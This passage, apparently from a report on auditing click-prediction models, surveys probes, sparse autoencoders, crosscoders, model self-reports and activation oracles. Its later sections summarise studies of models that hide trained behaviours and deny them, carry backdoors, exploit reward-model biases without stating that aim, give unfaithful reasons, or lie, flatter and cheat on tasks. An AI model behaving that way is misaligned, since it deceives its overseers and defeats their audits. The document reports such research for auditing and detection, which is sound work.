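In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes like this for 113 yes/no tasks, including recognizing front-page headlines, happy tweets and the names of basketball players. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a probe rates a random positive example above a random negative one.

A successful probe shows that the information is in the vector, but the score may not depend on it. Suppose a model's last vector has only three numbers and the output layer computes

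score = 0.5h₁ + 0h₂ − 0.2h₃

If h₂ is 3 for headlines about animals and 0 for all others, a probe will identify animal headlines perfectly. But the output layer multiplies h₂ by zero, so whether a headline is about animals has no effect on the score through h₂.

This is probably common in predictors built from language models. Ye and colleagues' training left nearly all of Llama's parameters unchanged, so their predictor should still represent most of what Llama had learned about grammar, geography and sports, whether or not that knowledge affects clicks.

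A probe can also detect the wrong concept. If most of the conflict headlines in its training set are political, it may learn to recognize politics instead of conflict.

*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* uses probes on a language model's activations to estimate the feedback it was trained on. An engagement predictor already outputs its score, so this method could be more useful for a model trained to write popular posts, which outputs no score.

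### Removing or strengthening a concept

To find out whether the model uses a concept, an auditor can change the concept inside the model and let the model finish its calculation. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of vectors. If d is that direction, scaled to length 1, the auditor can remove the concept from a vector h with

h′ = h − (h·d)d

The product h·d measures how far h extends in the direction d. Adding a multiple of d strengthens the concept instead.

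In the three-number model, a headline with the vector (2, 3, 1) scores 0.8. Removing the animal direction gives (2, 0, 1), which also scores 0.8. Removing the first direction gives (0, 3, 1), which scores −0.2, so whatever h₁ represents was adding 1.0 to the score.

The effect of a change in an earlier layer can depend on the rest of the headline, because the remaining layers process the changed vector. If the example predictor were a transformer, strengthening conflict in an early layer could raise the scores of political headlines and lower the scores of others. The auditor would have to split the results by topic, as with edited texts.

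Changing a vector avoids the side effects of rewriting the text, such as extra words or corrected typos. But the direction may also include related concepts, and a large change can produce a vector that the model would never compute from real text. Wiegreffe and Pinter made a similar objection to replacing attention weights by hand. A result is more convincing if editing the text moves the score the same way.

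### How a sparse autoencoder separates concepts

Probes require a list of concepts. This list is hard to get by checking which texts make each of the model's 4,096 numbers large, because a single number usually responds to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that is meant to separate these concepts by rewriting each vector as a few active units out of many. As Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, a large collection of texts covers many concepts, but any one text contains only a few.

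A common design works as follows:

1. The encoder multiplies the vector x by a learned matrix, which gives one value for each unit.
2. A sparsity rule keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. It also sets any negative values to zero. The result is z.
3. The decoder adds up the active units' directions, each multiplied by its value in z, to produce a reconstruction x̂.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the reconstruction loss, ‖x − x̂‖², which is the squared distance between the original and the copy.

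Because so few units are active for each text, the network can copy vectors well only if its units match patterns that recur across texts. Nobody specifies these patterns in advance. An autoencoder trained on news headlines learned units for patterns such as protests, cats, economic inequality and "how to" questions. The headline "Why are People In Mexico Taking To The Streets?" activates the protest unit even though it doesn't contain the word "protest".

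The units come without names. To name one, the auditor has a language model read texts that activate the unit strongly and others that activate it weakly or not at all, and describe the difference. A model then marks which texts in another set fit the description, and the auditor checks how well these marks agree with the unit's activity.

Units tend to be more specific when an autoencoder has more of them. With 16 units, an autoencoder for restaurant reviews might have a single unit for prices, and with 32 it might have separate units for high and low prices.

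### HypotheSAEs and the Upworthy headlines

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for concepts that predict clicks, a method they call HypotheSAEs. In each of 14,128 Upworthy headline tests, they paired the headline that had the highest click rate with the one that had the lowest. They left out tests from the period with faulty randomization. They used about 8,800 pairs for training, 1,000 for tuning and 4,400 for the final test, and no headline appeared in both the training and final test sets.

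The method has three steps:

1. **Learn the units.** A general-purpose embedding model from OpenAI turned each headline into 1,536 numbers. Movva and colleagues trained two autoencoders on these vectors, one with 256 units and one with 32, to get both specific and broad concepts.
2. **Select the units that predict clicks.** For each pair, they subtracted one headline's unit values from the other's and fitted a regression to predict the winner. The regression penalized large weights, which pushed most of them to exactly zero. They adjusted the penalty until 20 units remained.
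3. **Name the units.** GPT-4o read 10 headlines that activated a unit strongly and 10 that activated it weakly, and proposed three descriptions. The researchers kept the one that best matched the unit's activity on 200 examples.

Each description is a hypothesis about what predicts clicks. These hypotheses were tested on held-out headlines. GPT-4o-mini marked which headlines fit each description, and one regression estimated the effects of all 20 descriptions together. Fifteen effects were statistically significant after a correction for 20 tests. Headlines did better if they mentioned surprise or shock, embarrassing situations, or a video. They did worse if they asked the reader a question or mentioned politics, the environment or projects that help a community.

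Movva and colleagues compared this with three other methods:

| Method | How it finds hypotheses | Significant, out of 20 | AUC of all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | names units of a sparse autoencoder | 15 | 0.693 |
| NLParam | names units of a network trained to predict clicks | 5 | 0.660 |
| HypoGeniC | has a language model propose hypotheses from examples | 3 | 0.646 |
| BERTopic | groups headlines by topic and names the groups | 1 | 0.619 |

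Across this task and two others, on restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress, 45 of the 60 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs were significant, compared with at most 24 for any other method. The count favors lists with little overlap, because two versions of the same hypothesis make each other less likely to be significant in the regression. HypotheSAEs had a smaller advantage in AUC. All the methods relied on GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, and current models might propose much better hypotheses from examples.

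The method did find patterns that earlier work had missed. Five hypotheses from a previous study of the same archive had an AUC of 0.59, and adding the method's 15 significant hypotheses raised it to 0.70.

### When a unit's name doesn't fit

The regression selects units, but people read descriptions, and a description never matches its unit perfectly. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can matter. Let S be the difference in average outcome between texts with and without a property, where outcomes range from 0 to 1. Let a be the agreement between unit and description, meaning the share of the unit's texts that fit the description or the share of fitting texts that activate the unit, whichever is smaller. Then

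|S(description) − S(unit)| ≤ (1 − a)/q

where q is the share of texts that don't activate the unit or the share that don't fit the description, again whichever is smaller. For a concept found in 10% of headlines, with 80% agreement, the limit is 0.2/0.9 = 0.22. All but one of the 15 significant effects on headlines were between 0.09 and 0.16, so the proof alone can't guarantee that a description predicts anything. That is why the test on new headlines matters.

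A poor description of a unit can explain much less than a good one. In restaurant reviews, one unit's best description was about disputes over bills or refunds, and it explained 10% of the variation in ratings. Its worst description was, in general terms, about a restaurant trying to respond to a complaint, and it explained almost nothing.

On headlines, most of the drop in AUC came earlier, from replacing the original embeddings with the autoencoders' units. That step lowered the AUC by 0.08, and adding more units didn't help, perhaps because there were too few headlines to train them.

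### From describing clicks to auditing a predictor

In this form, HypotheSAEs describes the data rather than auditing an engagement predictor. Its embedding model was not trained on Upworthy's clicks, and its regression predicts what readers did rather than what a model outputs. A predictor trained on the same clicks could have learned something else.

In a 2025 experiment on YouTube thumbnails, a researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on an image model's representations of ordinary pictures and ran it on 524,288 thumbnails. For each of 952 units, the researcher found the median view count of the thumbnails that activated it most. The unit with the highest median, 38,685 views, responded to pictures of dips. The median for the whole dataset was 5,918. Food appeared in 32 of the 100 units with the highest medians and in only one of the 100 with the lowest. The ten units with the lowest medians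 all responded to sports.

The experiment didn't control for the channel or the upload date. The author points out that sports videos may get few views because people upload unedited matches to store them. The statistical test compared the units with random groups of videos, and almost any grouping by subject would look different from those. The author also tried 329 videos from a single channel, MrBeast. The units with the most views did well on held-out videos, but a random choice would have done at least as well 7.3% of the time. The units with few views followed the upload date so closely that the author dropped them.

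An auditor can adapt HypotheSAEs by using it to predict the *model's score* instead of clicks. This needs only black-box access, because the units come from a separate embedding model. Unlike clicks, scores have no sampling noise, and the auditor can score as many headlines as they like, including ones never tested on readers. Running the method on both scores and clicks would show where the model's predictions differ from readers' behavior.

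*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) takes a very similar approach to language models that judge text, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers looked for concepts that explain the models' preferences, especially where these differ from people's.

The regression still gives each unit one fixed weight. In the example predictor, conflict would get a weight of only 0.09 and could easily drop out, unless the autoencoder had a separate unit for *political* conflict. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses this by taking account of other variables, such as the topic, when selecting units. An auditor who supplied politics as a variable could find both effects of conflict.

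A larger autoencoder has thousands of units, so many would seem related to the score by chance. In *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, Carlson (2025) tests all the units of a ready-made autoencoder together and limits the probability of making more than a chosen number of false discoveries. The procedure can work with several hundred texts. It finds only associations with the score, so the auditor still has to edit texts to confirm that a concept affects it.

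### Units from the model's own layers

A general embedding may also lack something that the predictor uses. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to seven datasets of human choices between responses. Reddit users preferred personal anecdotes and encouragement to practical guidance, and liked informal language. With about four active per pair, the autoencoders' readable units achieved on average 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. The units kept 84% of what the embeddings could predict, so more of the gap with the reward model seems to come from the embeddings than from the autoencoders.

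These figures measure how well the units predict people, not how well they reproduce the reward model's scores. But they are a good reason to train the autoencoder on the predictor's own activations if the auditor can access them.

The closest example is *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 study of a reward model with about 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained autoencoders, each with about 32,000 units, on six of the model's layers. They used gradients to estimate every unit's effect on the reward, then removed the 300 most promising units one at a time and measured how much the reward actually changed.

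Removing a unit for "I don't know" raised one response's reward from 4.79 to 6.02. Other units responded to web addresses, which the model scored so low that an irrelevant fact about Paris got a higher reward than a made-up address. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer also raised its reward, as did having the chatbot admit to a mistake.

A reader of the study checked the training data and found that when only one response in a pair contained a web address, people had rejected that response 940 times and preferred it 199 times. The model had apparently learned a crude rule from this real tendency.

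The units left a lot unexplained. Removing the five most important units for web addresses didn't close the gap in reward, and edits based on some units, such as one for famous names, didn't work. The researchers had examined only the 2,000 pairs with the largest differences in reward, so they would have missed heuristics that matter elsewhere.

The last layer is especially attractive for an audit, because a linear output layer reads it directly. If the autoencoder rebuilds the last vector as a sum of unit values zᵢ times directions dᵢ, then

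score ≈ constant + z₁(w·d₁) + z₂(w·d₂) + …

where w contains the output layer's weights. Each unit gets a fixed weight, w·dᵢ, which the auditor can calculate without running any experiments. Even the example predictor would fit this form if its last layer had units for a number, a conflict and a political conflict, with weights of 0.4, −0.3 and 1.3. "Senators clash over 3 budget amendments" activates all three and scores 1.4. With good names for the units, this would already be a surrogate.

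In the study of the 7-billion-parameter model, the autoencoders for the later layers were the hardest to interpret and the least accurate. The researchers suggest that the vectors in a reward model's later layers may not be sums of a few concepts. Whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild can also affect the score, so an auditor should check how closely the formula matches the real scores on new headlines.

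A developer could avoid this problem by building the autoencoder into the predictor from the start. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) does this for a reward model, so that changing the output layer's weights adjusts the model's preferences.

Sparse autoencoders can also work on models that don't read text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025) trains one on a middle layer of a transformer that uses a person's past choices to predict the next item they will choose. *From Insight to Intervention* (2026) changes units in a recommender to control its bias toward popular items. A platform's ranking model may rely heavily on the viewer's history, and editing the text of a post would not reveal this reliance.

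### Whether simpler methods do as well

The main evidence against sparse autoencoders comes from tasks where the concept is known in advance. On their 113 tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes that read an autoencoder's units with ordinary methods that read the activations directly. For each task, they selected the method that did best on validation data. They selected an autoencoder probe in 14 tasks, and including these probes among the options made the final results slightly worse on average. Autoencoders also gave no overall advantage when training examples were few, unbalanced or mislabeled.

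Peng and colleagues describe similar results for steering, where researchers try to make a chatbot mention a given concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than strengthening a unit. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave such work a lower priority.

Peng and colleagues accept these findings but say they concern only known concepts. An auditor who wants to detect conflict can label examples and train a probe, and an autoencoder's copy of a vector can only lose information. The autoencoder is useful when the auditor doesn't know what to look for, because it supplies a list of candidates. An unreliable unit also matters less here, because once the auditor has used it to form the hypothesis that embarrassment raises scores, they can test embarrassment directly.

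This is a good argument for using autoencoders early in an audit and not relying on them later. But it comes from the five researchers who developed HypotheSAEs, and it leaves open whether simpler ways of discovering concepts work as well. A commenter on the study of the 7-billion-parameter model asked whether the researchers could have found the same heuristics by reading high-scoring responses and guessing. One of the researchers replied that units also help isolate an effect, since they can show when an edit has accidentally changed something else that affects the reward. The researchers hadn't compared the two approaches. Wang and colleagues found biases in reward models by having a language model propose them without access to the activations. A fair comparison would run both approaches on a predictor with planted heuristics.

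Another objection is that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn partly different units, which makes it harder to claim that either has found the model's real concepts. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) acknowledge this in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* but argue that larger autoencoders should recover more and more of a stable set of concepts, starting with the most common. They trained autoencoders of many sizes on two large embedding models. About 70% of the units in the autoencoders with roughly 4,000 units had a match in every larger autoencoder, up to 131,072 units. Between autoencoders trained on different kinds of text, 26% to 59% of units matched.

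That is considerably more stable than critics had suggested, but 30% of units still have no consistent match. They also varied the size and the data, so the result doesn't show how much changes between two identical runs. An auditor can train several autoencoders and look first at the concepts that keep appearing. A concept that appears only once may still be real, since a rare property could strongly affect the score, and the auditor can check it with a controlled edit.

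### Comparing the predictor with its base model

Most of what a predictor represents comes from its base model, the language model it started from. An auditor who has both models can compare them to look for what engagement training added. The simplest way is to compare their scores, which is how Jung and An found that training had reversed their model's preference for question headlines. To look for changes without naming them in advance, an auditor could run HypotheseSAEs with the difference between the two scores as the target.

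With white-box access, the auditor can also compare activations by giving both models the same headline and subtracting one model's activation vector from the other's at the same layer. The main finding of *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) is encouraging for audits, since predicting clicks on headlines is a narrow task.

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder for two models. It joins their vectors end to end, giving 8,192 numbers for two copies of Llama-3-8B, and uses one set of units to rebuild both halves. Units that help rebuild both halves represent shared concepts, while units that rebuild only the predictor's half may represent concepts that training added.

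*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) argues that crosscoders may be too indirect for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a trigger in the text sets off. A crosscoder has to represent everything in both models, but the auditor cares only about what changed between them, so the paper proposes modeling the change directly. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts crosscoders to narrow training.

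The two models can have different designs. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models from different developers, including a Llama and a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters each. The researchers trained the crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations, had Claude name the units, and then strengthened the relevant ones to check that the models' behavior changed as expected from the names. An auditor could use the same procedure when a platform replaces its predictor.

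Comparing activations can miss what a predictor has learned in a new output layer. If the developer trains only that layer and leaves the language model unchanged, the two models' activations are identical for every headline. Yet the new layer may have learned a large negative weight for question marks, which the language model already represented. The auditor therefore has to examine the output layer's weights as well.

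Comparing the models also would not reveal a preference that the predictor inherited unchanged, but that preference would affect the ranking of posts just as much as a heuristic learned from clicks.

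## Asking the model to state its own rules

A language model can produce sentences as well as scores, so an auditor could ask it why a headline scored highly. This takes seconds and needs no edited texts or autoencoders, but it is hard to know whether the answer accurately describes the model.

### Which predictors can answer

A chatbot prompted to rate headlines can produce an answer when asked what rules it uses. A model like Jung and An's can too, because it can still produce any word, even though its score is the difference between its output values for two words. Ye and colleagues' predictor can't, because they replaced the layer that produces words with one that produces a click rate.

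An auditor could put the old layer back in place of the scoring layer, since training left nearly all of Llama's parameters unchanged. The model would then write fluent answers, but they couldn't depend on the scoring layer's weights. If those weights held a penalty for question marks, the restored model would have no information about it. Pasting the headline and its score into a separate chatbot is weaker still, because the chatbot has no access to the scoring model and its answer would only be a guess.

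### Reporting known weights

The best test of self-reports uses a model whose rules the researchers know. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 characters who each make one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. Each kind of option has five attributes, such as ceiling height, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. A character always picks the option with the higher weighted sum.

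The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the weights the models were applying. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87. The researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute in separate sessions, so the models couldn't infer the answer by looking back at their choices.

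| Correlation of stated with actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. If both sets of weights roughly followed bell curves centered on zero, a correlation of 0.54 would mean that the model states the right direction for about 68% of attributes, and 0.74 would mean about 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

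These are old models, and current ones may do better. The task is close to an engagement predictor's, since both compare two options by a learned score, but it is easier in two ways. The prompt named the five attributes, whereas a headline model isn't given a list of the properties it uses. Each attribute also had one fixed weight, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can report that a property's effect depends on the topic, for example that conflict raises engagement in politics and lowers it elsewhere.

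### Naming a trained behavior

Plunkett and colleagues built on *Tell me about yourself*, in which Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of a broad tendency, such as taking risks. The models could then describe the tendency, although the examples never named it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on open models. One model learned to prefer risky lotteries, another to write insecure code, and others to steer the user into saying a secret word. The share of answers that reflected the trained behavior was 100% for risk, 82% for code, and 72% and 68% for the two secret words.

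Many of the questions offered a choice, such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" Asking a headline model similar questions would help with properties the auditor has already thought of, but controlled edits can measure those anyway.

The answers may also come from something simpler than self-examination. Plunkett and colleagues point out that training a model to take risks could also train it to describe itself as a risk-taker. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), a small model that learned to begin its answers with particular words also learned to answer questions about what its first word would be. An auditor can use such answers if they are accurate, whatever produces them.

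In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer open questions about themselves. They made hundreds of copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and gave each a known behavior, such as always choosing the cheapest home. Then they trained a single adapter, a small set of extra parameters that makes any of the copies describe its own behavior. They tested it on 56 other models that had hidden behaviors and were trained to deny them. An automated investigator with the adapter identified the behavior 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool.

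One of their tests, which is especially relevant to engagement predictors, used a model that had learned to exploit dozens of biases in reward models. In answer to 100 general questions, the model named 16 of its 52 behaviors with the adapter and two without it. It never stated the aim behind them all, which was to get high reward scores.

The adapter has a high rate of false reports, mostly of behaviors from its own training set. It also works less well for behaviors that the model already had when adapter training began. In a small test of two such behaviors, 8% and 10% of answers named them, compared with 22% and 26% when the model learned the behaviors later. The adapter is therefore likely to miss more of the heuristics that a predictor inherited from its base model than of those it learned later.

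### Reasons that leave out the cause

Researchers usually test a model's stated reasons by planting a cue. They might add an authority's opinion to a multiple-choice question, check whether it changes the model's answer, and see whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes early experiments in which such cues systematically influenced models that never mentioned them. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, mention the cues significantly more often than other models do.

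Stated reasons can also include things that hardly matter. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanations mentioned an increase in a probability at least 92% of the time, but the increase changed its decision in only 30% of cases. Other changes altered models' decisions without appearing in their explanations. The models named changes to numbers more readily than changes to prose, so a headline model might cite a digit more readily than tone.

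In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied causes that arise in ordinary use rather than planted ones. An AI investigator noticed odd behavior in a model's responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function that returns random numbers and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" cut the errors to 1 in 30. A full investigation costs about $1 to $2.

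An auditor can also ask the model for an edit instead of a reason, for example the smallest change to a headline that would turn a high score into a low one. The auditor can then check the answer by scoring the edited headline. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models tend to propose edits that change their answer but are much larger than necessary, and that smaller edits change it less often. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models propose edits that work more often. A prompt that guided the models with rationales produced smaller edits, closer to the ones people would choose. These explanations were more convincing but less faithful, because the edits changed the models' decisions less often.

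Even a correct reason may not cover the case an auditor cares about. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations helped people most when the model also applied the stated criterion to the next question. They often didn't help when the next question changed an important condition that the explanation hadn't addressed. "Conflict helps" has this gap because it leaves out the topic.

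### Repeating advice about viral headlines

Headlines pose a particular problem, because language models have read a great deal of advice about what goes viral. A model can use that advice to write a sensible answer, such as "it creates curiosity and uses a specific number", without drawing on anything about how it scored the headline. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, discuss a similar case. A model described the process behind its own "creative" writing, and they argue that this was not valid introspection. People also invent reasons for their own behavior, as Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?*

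Advice the model has repeated from articles is hard to detect because some of it is right. A model trained on real clicks has probably learned some of the same patterns, so an answer taken from an article could match several of its heuristics by coincidence.

In their main experiment, Plunkett and colleagues chose the weights at random, so a model couldn't use common sense to guess, for example, that Macbeth likes low ceilings. They also tested preferences that they hadn't trained into the models. For these, GPT-4o's stated weights had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual ones, rising to 0.71 after training on correct reports. Common sense could account for part of both figures, because a model can use it to guess untrained preferences.

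An easy check is to put the same questions to the base model. Any rule that appears in both models' answers is weak evidence about what training on clicks added. Jung and An's model would make a good test, since it favored question headlines before training and disfavored them afterward. An answer from the trained model that question headlines lower the score would be much more informative than an answer that they attract readers, which would repeat either common advice or the model's old preference.

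### Models that read another model's activations

A second model can answer questions about the first one's activations, so the first model doesn't have to produce text. This makes the approach attractive for predictors that output only a score.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of a language model, called oracles, to answer questions about the model's activations. They insert activation vectors from the model under study into the oracle's activations, at placeholder positions in a prompt, and add a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" Training used about a million examples and, for an 8-billion-parameter model, took only 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor. An oracle trained on the original model also works on fine-tuned copies. On models that had learned to hide a secret word, it found the word 21% of the time, compared with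 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. But it often guesses wrong, and it isn't trained to express doubt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that an oracle may reconstruct the input text from the activations and answer from that.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to explain a model's activations without asking the model questions. One model describes an activation vector in words, and another tries to rebuild the vector from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, much as a sparse autoencoder learns units that allow one. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led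 the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

The descriptions also contain false details, and a description that identifies a vector doesn't necessarily explain it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system whose descriptions identified the right vector among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although simple probes classified the same vectors better. According to *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an autoencoder can be reused on lightly fine-tuned copies of its model to describe how they differ from the original. It doesn't yet match the best methods for comparing models.

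The most important result for an auditor is that activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders did not help Claude Opus 4.8 predict which prompt edits would change a model's behavior. In the 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues, its predictions with each tool were no better than those it made from the transcript alone. The tools usually described both the feature and the behavior but not the link between them. For edits that did change the behavior, the natural language autoencoder described the causal link in 0.6% of cases. An audit needs that link, and probes don't supply it either.

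Newer versions haven't solved this. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave the autoencoder access to activations from more layers and positions and rewarded accurate claims. Results improved on most of their tests, but not on the test of whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different input.

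The strongest recent results come from training a model to answer questions about itself in a separate role. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gave Qwen3.6-27B an "observer" that shares the assistant's weights and was trained on questions whose answers the researchers had checked against the assistant's behavior. In tests of whether the assistant had, for example, lied, flattered a user or cheated on a task, the observer had a mean AUC of 0.907, compared with 0.796 for an activation oracle and 0.776 for asking the assistant directly.

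Two larger models trained on the same data reached only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that sharing weights gives the observer information that other models lack. *Looking Inward* (2024) also found that models predict their own behavior better than other models trained on the same data. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained two 8-billion-parameter models to predict the effects of prompt edits. Each did as well on the other model as on itself. The findings may differ because most of the observer's tests concerned what the assistant had already done rather than the effects of edits. An auditor mainly needs to predict the effects of edits, and an outside model trained on the results of earlier edits may do that just as well.

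### Testing each stated heuristic

An auditor should treat every heuristic the model states as a hypothesis and test it by editing texts. Suppose the example predictor could write, and an auditor asked it to explain its highest scores. Every headline that scores 1.0 or more is about a political conflict, so "conflict helps" would be a true explanation of each one. But every headline that scores −0.3 also mentions a conflict, so the auditor should ask about low scores too.

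Each answer then has to become a prediction about what an edit will do to the score:

| Stated heuristic | Effect of adding the property | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Numbers help" | +0.4 in every headline | true |
| "Conflict helps" | +1.0 in politics, −0.3 elsewhere | partly true |
| "Politics helps" | +1.3 with a conflict, 0 without | partly true |
| "Curiosity helps" | 0 | false |

The average effect of 0.09 alone would seem to confirm the second statement. Asking the model for exceptions might produce a better answer, such as "conflict helps only in politics", which predicts a gain in political headlines and no change in the others. Editing the headlines would confirm the gain but also reveal a loss of 0.3 in the others, which even the better answer omits.

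## Checking whether the audit's findings are right

An auditor can confirm every heuristic on a list by editing headlines, but the list may still be incomplete. Edits also can't show whether the auditor's methods would find a heuristic that nobody suspected, or whether the model would have the same heuristics if the developer retrained it. Each of these questions needs its own test. Only experiments on readers can show whether they prefer the headlines that the model scores highly.

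### Predicting scores from the list

To test completeness, the auditor turns the list into a surrogate and compares its predictions with the real scores:

1. Label a random sample of headlines for every property on the list.
2. Fit a weight for each property, and for any combination the audit has found, to the predictor's scores.
3. Label a fresh sample of headlines and predict their scores with the same weights.
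4. Calculate the share of the variance that the surrogate explains, which is 1 minus its mean squared error divided by the variance of the scores.

The fresh sample is essential. Twenty properties form 190 pairs, so a surrogate that includes every property and every pair has 210 weights. If it were fitted to 400 headlines, it would explain about 53% of the variance in their scores even if none of the properties had anything to do with the score, but it would be useless for predicting the scores of new headlines.

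The scores of the example predictor have a variance of 0.219. Adding properties to the surrogate in order gives:

| Properties in the surrogate | Variance explained | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.040 | 18% |
| Number, conflict | 0.042 | 19% |
| Number, conflict, politics | 0.131 | 60% |
| The same, plus conflict in politics | 0.219 | 100% |

An auditor who adds properties one at a time could drop conflict at the second step and never try the combination in the last row.

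The overall share of variance explained can also hide how badly a surrogate does on particular content. The surrogate with three separate effects explains only 29% of the variance among political headlines and 39% among the rest. Much of its success comes from distinguishing the two groups, which doesn't help an editor who covers only the Senate. It also ranks some headlines in the wrong order. It predicts 0.46 for a political headline with no conflict and no number, whose real score is 0, and 0.21 for a nonpolitical headline with a number and no conflict, whose real score is 0.4.

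### What the unexplained part can mean

Unlike clicks, a predictor's scores don't depend on chance, so the unexplained part must come from something the predictor computes or from a mistake in the surrogate. The surrogate may be missing a heuristic, but it may also leave out a combination of properties it already lists, or assume that a second number in a headline adds as much as the first. The labels may also be wrong. If the labeling model misjudges conflict in 10% of headlines, even the exact rule of the example predictor explains only about 83% of the variance. An auditor can estimate this part by having people check a sample of the labels. Some of what remains may have no short description, since a large model could make thousands of small adjustments for particular words, and a surrogate that included them all would be almost as hard to understand as the model.

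Even if the list leaves little of the variance unexplained, it may be missing something important. Suppose the example predictor also subtracts 1 from its prediction for any headline that names a certain company, and one headline in 1,000 does. This penalty is as large as the effect of conflict in politics, but it accounts for less than 0.5% of the variance. The auditor could find it by sorting the headlines by the surrogate's error. In a sample of 10,000, about ten headlines would have large errors, all naming the company.

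The surrogate can also predict well for the wrong reason. If nearly all political headlines name a politician, "names a politician" predicts scores on ordinary content about as well as "is about politics". Edited headlines can separate the two, so the surrogate should also have to predict how much a specific edit changes a score. Karvonen and colleagues judge explanations of chatbots by a similar standard.

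### Recovering a rule and applying it to new cases

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much like this test in *Pando*. They trained 720 copies of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to make yes/no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each copy followed its own random rule based on one to four of the facts. GPT-5.1 saw ten of a copy's decisions and wrote down the rule it inferred, which GPT-4.1 then applied to 90 new cases. In some runs GPT-5.1 also received the output of one interpretability tool. The most useful tool was relevance patching, a refined version of the gradient methods that attribute a score to words.

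| Facts in the true rule | Accuracy from decisions alone | With relevance patching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 96.6% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 70.9% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 60.8% |

Always giving a copy's more common answer would be right 50% to 60% of the time, so the rules recovered for four facts were almost useless. Relevance patching helped more with naming the relevant facts than with stating the rule. For four facts, it named them with an F1 score of 56.7%, compared with 34.0% from decisions alone. An audit can likewise list many of the right properties but predict scores poorly if it gets the thresholds or combinations wrong.

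Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate values into words, did no better than the decisions alone. Zhong and colleagues found that the logit lens mostly reflected which fact it was reading, whether or not the rule used that fact. Gradients reflected the rule much more than the logit lens did. An AI agent then spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the method. It tried and discarded attention weights, and its best version beat relevance patching by only one or two percentage points.

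In the same experiment, Zhong and colleagues also measured how much it helps to ask a model for its reasons. They had trained some copies to give the true reason for a decision and others to give a false one. The stated reasons raised accuracy from 73.0% to 81.8% when they were true and lowered it from 75.0% to 73.1% when they were false.

Ten decisions is a very small sample, and the tools' advantage shrank as the number of decisions grew. The auditor of an engagement predictor can usually score thousands of headlines. But each copy's input listed the ten facts that could matter, and nobody has such a list for headlines.

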